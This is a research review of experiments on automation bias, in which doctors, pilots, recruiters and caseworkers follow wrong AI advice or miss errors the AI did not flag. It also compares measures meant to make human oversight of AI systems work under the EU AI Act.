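Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but imperfect, and the students who had only their instruments did better. Students with the computer missed events that it failed to flag (omission errors) and followed recommendations that their instruments contradicted (commission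 errors).

In a report for NASA, *Automation*, Skitka's group compared how people handled exactly the same events with and without the aid. They concluded that the omission errors came from having the aid, not from the carelessness that might set in during any long monitoring task. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly, a pattern that recurs in most later experiments.

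In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias is largely a matter of attention. Someone with several things to do gives less attention to the task that a machine seems to be handling. If the machine then fails to flag a problem, nobody is looking for it. If it gives a wrong recommendation, the person may not check the other evidence, or may look at it without taking it in. They concluded that the bias affects both novices and experts and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

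Researchers have since tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service as they interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without it, but only 39% when they worked with it. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time when using AI, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts this pattern. However, the experiment was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

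### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Many of the recent experiments come from medicine, where surgery or a panel of specialists can often establish the right diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported one of the largest effects. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram was shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

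Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. However, every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without one. As in the example of the 100 files, the gap between the two figures for each group includes the benefit of right advice as well as the harm of wrong advice.

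In one experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments in 200 knee scans, once with the diagnoses of a real AI system and once without, two weeks apart. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it, even though the AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings. When the AI was wrong about a scan that a clinician diagnosed correctly without it, the clinician gave the wrong answer with the AI about a quarter of the time.

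That happened in 132 of the 8,000 readings. The AI corrected a clinician's mistake far more often, in 833 readings, but the 132 were still nearly half of the 290 mistakes that clinicians made with its help. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, and one said that its mistakes were obvious. An auditor who only asked these clinicians whether they had followed wrong advice would have received a sincere but incorrect answer.

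Language models pose another problem because they can cite sources for a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its citations. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer.

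The citations seem to have mattered a lot. Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one cited source supported the model's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. But the researchers didn't assign good or bad citations at random, so a persuasive source may have changed the physicians' minds, or physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been readier to see support for the model's.

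Chanda and colleagues reserve the term "automation bias" for people who accept nearly everything the AI suggests, so they don't apply it to their overall result. The AI Act's wording is broader, since it covers "over-relying" as well as relying automatically. A physician who abandons a third of their correct answers when the model's answer differs could well be over-relying in that sense, even if their overall accuracy has improved.

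The experiment most directly relevant to the AI Act's training requirement is a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants were physicians registered in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half of the physicians the recommendations unchanged and, for the other half, inserted errors into three of the six.

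The physicians given unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores in the flawed ones by about 28 points. Physicians didn't have to look at the recommendations, so the harm came from advice they chose to use.

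Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The course may have reduced the harm considerably or not at all. The trial does show that people can complete a serious course on the weaknesses of AI and still follow wrong AI advice, so a course certificate is weak evidence that an overseer would catch the AI's errors.

### Discriminatory recommendations in hiring and lending

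The errors in these medical experiments mostly concerned individual cases, but an AI system can also err consistently in one direction. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians from 13 US states advice from systematically biased models. AuntMinnie reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7%, below their level without AI. In recruitment and lending, a systematic error may amount to discrimination, which is one of the harms Article 14 is meant to prevent.

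The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested this with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). First, 528 members of the public played the role of applicants by adding up numbers against the clock and deciding how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models on the results.

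Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants and earned money based on how well a chosen applicant had done. One group decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this third group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

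The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

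The recommendations nevertheless changed who was successful. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. A system can shift the outcome for a whole group by tipping a fairly small share of decisions in the same direction, even if its users often reject its advice.

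Frequent overrides do not prove independent judgment. An inspector who saw professionals reject nearly half of the recommendations might well conclude that oversight was working. To find the discrimination, the inspector would have to compare outcomes for men and women, with and without the AI.

The researchers also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Some may have accepted a biased recommendation because they thought the company would want it, and teaching such people about automation bias would do little good. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the project, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough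 to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

### Experiments that found no automation bias

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in three experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it. They followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert.

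Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group. They found it in their second experiment, with 904 participants, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, but they did not find it among the civil servants. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal, in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and the experiment can't rule out others.

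These results conflict less with the medical ones than they first appear to, because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with a human adviser, and people may follow both too readily. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally. Skitka's group, by contrast, compared people who had an aid with people who had none. People may defer to advice in general, with automation simply supplying a lot of it. It makes no difference to an applicant wrongly refused housing aid whether the caseworker would have trusted a colleague just as much.

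Other experimenters have found that people reject correct advice more often than they accept incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. Such comparisons depend partly on how much correct and incorrect advice participants receive. The experiment covered commission errors but not omission errors.

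Relying too little on a good AI system can cancel out its benefit. In one experiment, professional radiologists did no better on average with AI predictions because they gave them too little weight. Sánchez describes a similar result from a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians failed to benefit. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions.

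Vaccaro and colleagues combined such results from 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. Later trials have not overturned these findings. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, reviewed in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but the physicians with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

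If overseers start from an AI's output and end up less accurate than the AI, their overrides have introduced more errors than they removed, as the South team's did in the earlier example. The legal requirement can still serve a purpose, because besides improving average accuracy, an overseer may be there to notice that a system has broken down or that it treats one group of applicants unfairly.

Over-reliance and under-reliance can also occur in the same people. In the dermatology experiment, physicians failed to take the model's advice 36% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and gave up their own answer 35% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. They had trouble telling good advice from bad, so trusting the model more or less overall would have reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

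### What experience protects against

Two other experiments also compared people with different levels of experience. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. About half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists read brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there.

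| Experiment | What the figures compare | Least experienced group | Most experienced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Correct ratings with right and with wrong advice | 79.7% and 19.8% | 82.3% and 45.5% |
| Breast-imaging reports | Correct treatment decisions with right and with wrong advice | 77.3% and 45.3% | 90.7% and 89.3% |
| Brain scans with a false alarm | Scans rated normal without and with AI | 63.3% and 23.3% | 63.3% and 63.3% |
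| Knee scans | Correct diagnoses lost to wrong advice, per clinician | 4.5 out of 200 | 1.6 out of 200 |

In all four experiments, wrong advice harmed the least experienced people most. Its effect on the most experienced ranged from no measurable harm to a loss of more than a third of their accuracy. Parasuraman and Manzey were therefore right that experts are not immune, but experience clearly reduces the harm. The two results that show experts almost unaffected come from very small samples, with 30 readings per group for the brain scans and ten trainees per group for the breast imaging.

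The knee-scan experiment also suggests that experience with the particular task protected people more than seniority did. The clinicians most vulnerable to wrong advice were orthopaedic doctors with five to ten years of practice but no specialist training in sports injuries. Trainees in sports medicine, with only one to three years of experience, were less likely to be misled. Task experience may also have protected the advanced trainees in the breast-imaging experiment, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology. A benefits office should therefore be cautious about citing a caseworker's 15 years of service as evidence of competence if that person has only recently started handling housing aid.

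Knowledge of the task probably helps because it lets people notice when the AI is wrong. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked the trainees to rate their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Among advanced trainees, the median fell from 5 for correct estimates to 1 for wrong ones. Among early-stage trainees, it fell only from 4 to 3. The early-stage trainees had some doubts, but often not enough to act on. When the AI gave a low risk for a case that was cancer, they chose the right next step only 48% of the time, compared with 92% when it gave a high risk.

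Experience offers less protection when the AI fails to give a warning than when it makes a wrong suggestion, which an expert can at least disagree with. The ten NHS readers in the eye-tracking experiment already worked in breast screening but still overlooked many of the cancers that the AI had not marked.

The people most easily misled by AI may also gain the most from it, so restricting it to experts would not necessarily be a good response. In the knee-scan experiment, the non-specialist clinicians' accuracy rose from 79.0% to 95.5% with AI, while the experts' rose only from 96.5% to 98.2%. The case for experienced overseers is stronger where the system errs often or where each error does serious harm.

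### From the laboratory to real work

The most striking results come from the most artificial experiments. Sánchez cautions against applying the mammography results directly to clinics because the AI system was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and the radiologists' answers had no consequences for patients.

Total harm depends most on how often the AI is wrong. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists were about 60 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in that experiment, this lowers their overall accuracy by 18 points compared with a system that is always right. If 2% are wrong, the same susceptibility lowers it by 1.2 points. But susceptibility may change with the error rate. People who see an error in every third or fourth case have good reason to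 be on guard, while rare errors may be harder to notice, which matters for tests with planted errors.

The experimental setting could distort the results in either direction. Participants who know that no patient will suffer may make less effort to check the advice. But they may also check it more carefully than a caseworker with a backlog would, because they know that someone is studying them and they usually have fewer interruptions. An experimenter can't correct for these influences without knowing how large each one is.

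*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that used a real model's mistakes, so the error rate was closer to that of ordinary use. Pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI assistance, and the model was wrong in 120 (2.3%). In 12 of those 120, a pathologist adopted the model's error and became less accurate as a result. That share, one in ten, is much smaller than the quarter in the knee-scan experiment, which counted only diagnoses that clinicians had got right alone. Overall, accuracy improved more often than it fell. Twelve cases are too few for a precise rate, and results might differ for pathologists in another hospital with another model.

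Large trials in real clinics show that AI assistance can bring substantial benefits despite automation bias. Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Such a trial measures the result of the whole screening process, so it doesn't show how often radiologists followed the AI when it was wrong.

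The trial that most directly tested for automation bias in daily work used a chatbot that questioned patients before they saw a specialist. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. For patients who used it, the specialist received a report with a medical history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial included 111 specialists.

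Tao and colleagues checked whether the specialists were copying the chatbot by testing whether a statistical classifier could tell notes on patients who had used it from notes on patients who hadn't. The classifier did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences between the two groups in how specialists recorded histories, examined patients, made diagnoses, ordered tests or planned treatment. They call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content" in that setting.

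The result is evidence against the fear that doctors will simply paste a chatbot's text into their notes, but it is much weaker evidence about how they handle wrong advice. If the chatbot usually suggested what the specialist would have written anyway, the notes would look the same whether the specialist thought independently or copied. The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of the cases the researchers checked and disagreed in only a few per cent. In the rest, the specialist had left no note to compare.

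The researchers did not plant errors or report what specialists did when the chatbot was wrong. Ten harmful diagnoses accepted without question would hardly show up in a comparison of about 2,000 sets of notes. The trial therefore can't show how often specialists catch the chatbot's errors, even though it took place under realistic conditions that most experiments lack. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each of the chatbot's reports, which is hardly long enough to check a suggested diagnosis.

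## Experiments on measures against automation bias

A software company or a benefits office can try to reduce automation bias in many ways, from a paragraph in the manual to a second caseworker on every file. Experimenters test such a measure by giving the same wrong outputs to people with and without it. A measure may reduce commission errors without reducing omission errors, and it may also lead people to reject more correct outputs.

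### Telling people about the bias

A warning is the easiest measure to introduce, and awareness is the only protection against automation bias that the AI Act names. Skitka's group tested several kinds of instruction in a second flight-simulator experiment, also described in the NASA report *Automation*. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs with a computer aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. They all knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always right. The trainers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and another that they must. They taught a third group about the tendency to over-rely on such aids, the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.

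Students taught about the bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told that they must check and 3.84 for those told only that they could. None of the training reduced omission errors. For half of the students, the screen also added the word "Verify" to every instruction, which had no measurable effect on either kind of error.

Learning about the bias therefore helped, but the students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, which is compatible with this result if "prevent" means eliminate. Overrating the machine is not the only cause of the problem. Students in the NASA group's first experiment followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy,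 putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

A more recent experiment on recruitment gives less reason to rely on warnings. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. An AI dashboard rated the applicants but made three mistakes per job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. The researchers warned one group that similar systems had made errors and told them to check all the relevant information.

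In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the unwarned group. But they didn't choose significantly better applicants in either task. They rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 on a five-point scale compared with 3.72. The task was easy, so a warning had little room to improve the results. On average, every group chose more than four of the five best applicants. Still, if a caseworker opens more pages or feels more confident, an auditor can't take that as proof of better decisions.

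The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had also received a warning but still followed the discriminatory AI as readily as others followed the fair one. These experiments suggest that explaining an AI's specific errors to overseers helps, while a general instruction to check the output seems to do little.

### Training people with the system's failures

People may remember a failure better if they have experienced it than if they have only heard about it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 23 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. During training, all the students heard that the aid could fail, and about half also encountered two faults for which it raised no alarm. For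 the others, it worked perfectly.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% didn't notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%, presumably because the first group had by then experienced a miss too.

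For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students followed it, and having experienced missed alarms made no difference. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues describe, people exposed to wrong diagnoses during training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. People seem to lose trust only in the function that failed.

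A training course for the benefits office would therefore need at least two kinds of practice file: one in which the software wrongly counts a one-off insurance payment as income and recommends refusal, and one in which it fails to flag a letter of dismissal. A course with only the first kind might not reduce omission errors, even if every caseworker passed the final test.

Such training takes attention as well as time. Students who had experienced missed alarms looked up information about a third more often when nothing was wrong. Looking up information also did not always prevent errors, since one in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had called up all the readings they needed to refute it.

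The experiment was small, and the test came straight after the training, so it can't show whether the effect lasts for months. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed. They found that failures had a particularly strong effect on how people used the aid afterwards. One fresh error might therefore revive the lesson of a course faster than a long run of correct outputs would weaken it, but this can't be assumed without retesting.

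The value of training users is harder to judge with language models. The 2025 trial described earlier, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had no untrained group for comparison. To test whether the older results hold for language models, an experimenter would have to compare physicians trained on the model's real failures with physicians who had only heard about such failures.

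### Holding people responsible for accuracy

People may check less because they feel the machine shares responsibility. In the NASA group's first experiment, students who thought the aid was meant to take over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. If this belief causes the errors, making people answerable for their decisions should reduce the errors.

Skitka's group tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in a flight-simulation study published in 2000. According to Kupfer and colleagues' summary, people held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid more and showed less automation bias. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had earlier found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots. Whatever the experimenters had told them, pilots who reported feeling accountable did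 check more and make fewer errors. This doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

The recruitment experiment came closest to what an employer might do to comply with the law. The researchers told one group that Article 22 of the GDPR obliged them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. This group reported feeling more responsible than the group without the notice, but they didn't check significantly more or choose better applicants.

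Kupfer and colleagues suggest two explanations. Everyone in an experiment expects to be evaluated in some way, so an extra notice may add little. Earlier research also indicates that people decide better when they are accountable for how they reach a decision rather than for its result. A manager who asks a caseworker to explain which documents they compared may therefore achieve more than one who reprimands them after someone successfully appeals the decision.

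If managers blame caseworkers only for wrongly granting aid, caseworkers have a reason to override correct recommendations to grant it. An office that used accountability to reduce over-reliance would need to hold caseworkers accountable for wrongly refusing aid as well as wrongly granting it, and for accuracy rather than speed.

### Making people think before they see the output

Designers can change when people see the advice. Psychologists call a design that interrupts quick, habitual judgment a cognitive forcing function. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs in an online experiment with 199 participants. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four.

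In one design, participants gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion. A second made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with ordinary designs, which showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with a version of the task without AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% and 27% of the time, respectively, compared with 49% without AI. The forcing designs therefore recovered roughly half of the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong. The researchers found no significant differences among the forcing designs (answering first, waiting and clicking).

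The improvement did not carry over to the total score. Participants identified the right ingredient in 56% of all questions with the ordinary designs and 57% with the forcing designs. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that when the AI was right, people scored slightly lower with the forcing designs (about 67%) than with the ordinary ones (about 72%). This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, and a gap this small could be due to chance. But we would expect such a gap if people who become more sceptical of wrong advice also use right advice less.

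Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they resisted wrong suggestions best with the systems they liked and trusted least. An office that chose its software by staff preference might therefore pick the version with the weakest protection. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, they found the best replacement 11% of the time, up from 2%, while other participants improved only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups got much better at the easier step of spotting which ingredient to remove.

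Physicians working with language models have not shown the same advantage from deciding first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference too small for the trial to detect reliably. The physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which are the decisions that would most affect a patient.

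This result doesn't contradict the online experiment, because the two measured different things. The physicians' trial used the AI's own answers, which were usually good, so physicians who relied on them generally benefited. Buçinca's group separately measured what happened when the AI was wrong. Deciding first may protect people from a poor system's errors, but it may also slow them down when the system is good.

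Deciding before seeing the model's output gives limited protection against automation bias. The physicians in the dermatology experiment answered alone first, but when the model was wrong, they still gave up about a third of their correct answers. People who have committed to an answer can compare it with the output, but they still have to work out which is right.

Everett and colleagues also noticed a problem that older decision aids didn't have. When physicians went first, they pasted their answers into the conversation, and the AI's supposedly independent analysis then tended to repeat them. All three of a physician's initial diagnoses reappeared in the AI's list in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The physician could easily mistake this repetition for a second opinion. A provider can avoid this problem by generating the AI's analysis before the system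 receives the overseer's view, and hiding the analysis until the overseer has recorded that view.

Deciding before seeing any flags could reduce omission errors, since a caseworker who reads the whole file first might find the dismissal letter. Neither experiment tested this. A pause that begins only when a recommendation appears would be less likely to help, because a missing flag would not trigger it.

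*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies cognitive forcing functions to plans that a language model draws up for a writing task, cautions that excessive disruption can increase mental load, worsen performance and reduce trust. For the benefits office, with 1,000 applications a month, 30 seconds of enforced waiting per file would add more than eight hours of work a month. That is acceptable if caseworkers use the time to read the file, but the delay does not ensure that they will.

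### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations are meant to let people see when the system's reasoning is faulty, but this works only if people make the effort to examine each one. According to Buçinca and colleagues, people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. In their experiment, people using the ordinary designs did badly when the AI was wrong, even though every suggestion came with an explanation.

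Later experiments with clinicians had similar results. *AI Consilium* reports that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased advice in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians more often gave up a correct answer when a cited source seemed to support the model's wrong one. But when the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician also adopted the model's answer more often if a cited source seemed to support it (77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise).

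A persuasive explanation makes people more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. This improves overall accuracy if the system is usually right, and step-by-step reasoning from a language model can help physicians more than an answer alone. But an auditor can't treat an explanation as a safeguard against the system's errors. To help people notice errors, an explanation has to give them something they can check independently, such as the payslip from which the software took an applicant's income.

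Buçinca's group found no significant benefit from adding a confidence score to an explanation, even though a score could be more useful in showing people where to look. Their note appeared only when the AI was uncertain. Because it came from the same system that made the mistake, it would not appear when that system was confidently wrong.

In a randomised trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) took the rating from other systems instead. They asked 72 physicians to diagnose six written cases and let them consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Participants needed at least ten hours of training in using a language model, according to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrialsFinder.

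Half of the physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The others also saw its accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families. Physicians given this extra information scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

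This is the most encouraging recent result, because it shows that a change to the interface can help people who have already had training. But the physicians received the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case signals together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The score also averages results for correct and flawed recommendations, so it could hide some increase in how many correct ones physicians rejected.

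The method depends on other models catching the error. If all three shared ChatGPT's mistake, a green light would make wrong advice more convincing. Before relying on such signals, the software company in the benefits example would have to check them against cases where its own system is known to fail, such as applications from self-employed people. A traffic light would also not reveal a document that every model had overlooked.

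### Reducing workload and time pressure

If automation bias is largely a matter of attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey argued, a lighter workload should reduce omission errors in particular. But introducing an AI system doesn't necessarily lighten the workload. Students in the first NASA experiment found the work equally difficult with and without the computer's help.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, sometimes under time pressure. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, wrong advice from the AI led them to abandon an initial estimate that was on the correct side of a 25% threshold. This happened about equally often with and without time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger when time was short.

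The researchers had too few usable cases for a proper statistical test, so this is weak evidence. It also covers only commission errors in a single task, so an office can infer little from it about caseworkers who answer the telephone while reviewing files, where the harm should be greatest according to the theory. Giving caseworkers fewer files per day is still a reasonable precaution, but these results don't prove that it will help them catch more errors.

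### Adding a second reviewer

The NASA experiment with 144 students tested whether a second person would catch errors that the first missed, by comparing 48 people working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" operated the controls and the "co-pilot" helped to monitor the instruments while also solving multiplication problems. In the published version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

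The NASA report gives social loafing as one reason a second person might not help, since people often make less effort when they share a task. In an older experiment described in the report, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A caseworker who knows that a colleague will also look at a file may read it less carefully, and the colleague may assume that the first caseworker has already found any problems.

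Article 14(5) of the AI Act nevertheless relies on a second person for remote biometric identification. The crew experiment doesn't prove that this rule is useless, because the participants were students who watched the same screen together, one of them had other work to do, and only one could act. The Act instead requires each person to verify the match separately and make their own judgment.

A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers' errors are more independent. Suppose that each reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs, as the North team did in the earlier example, and that either can block an output. If their errors are completely independent, both will miss 16% of the wrong outputs (0.4 × 0.4), so together they will catch 84%. If the second reviewer copies the first, they will still catch only 60%. Real pairs will usually fall between these figures, because a convincing wrong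 output is likely to mislead both reviewers.

A second reviewer also increases wrong rejections. If the two judged independently, they would reject 9.75% of right outputs instead of 5%. Out of 1,000 recommendations of which 100 are wrong, they would correct 84 wrong ones but reject about 88 right ones. Compared with no review, one reviewer reduced wrong decisions by 15, while two would increase them by about four.

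This trade-off may be worthwhile for biometric identification, since stopping an innocent person because of a false match can do more harm than failing to act on a correct one. It is harder to justify for housing aid, where an error in either direction can be serious. The office could instead have the two caseworkers discuss any disagreement after each has recorded a view.

To fulfil the purpose of Article 14(5), a deployer should hide the first person's conclusion from the second, give both access to the original images and record their judgments separately. Two signatures on one form can't show that this happened. Even a well-run double check covers only the matches the system reports, so it doesn't protect against omission errors in which the system fails to recognise someone who is in the database.

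### Who can put the measures in place

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that deployers control many of the causes of automation bias, so a provider can rarely deal with it alone. Most of the measures in the table below need both organisations to contribute. For example, the provider might supply a list of known failures and the deployer might set aside time to practise with them.

| Measure | Strength of evidence | Side effects | Who controls it |
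|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching people about the bias | Moderate for commission errors; no effect on omission errors in the NASA experiment; bare reminders did not help | May raise confidence without raising accuracy | Provider supplies the information; deployer trains |
| Practising with the system's failures | Promising but from small experiments; helps with the kind of failure practised | Takes time; more checking when nothing is wrong | Deployer, using failures the provider discloses |
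| Accountability for accuracy | Mixed; a legal notice had no measurable effect | Could encourage defensive overrides if one-sided | Deployer |
| Deciding before seeing the output | Mixed; fewer commission errors online, no overall advantage for physicians; effect on omission errors untested in these experiments | Slower; a language model may echo the person's answer | Provider builds it; deployer makes sure people use it |
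| Forced wait or advice on request | Moderate for commission errors, from one online experiment | Feels more complex; possibly less use of right advice | Mainly provider |
| Explanations and citations | Fairly consistent evidence that they do not reliably protect against wrong advice | Can make wrong advice more persuasive | Provider |
| Confidence signals | One positive randomised trial using other models' ratings; no added benefit from the system's own confidence | Could mislead if the models share an error | Provider |
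| Less workload or time pressure | Weak; time pressure made errors larger but not more frequent | Higher staff costs | Deployer |
| Second reviewer | No benefit in pairs who shared a task; separate review not tested there | Higher staff costs; more wrong rejections if either person can block an output | Deployer; Article 14(5) requires it for remote biometric identification, with exceptions |

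## What training records and oversight protocols can show

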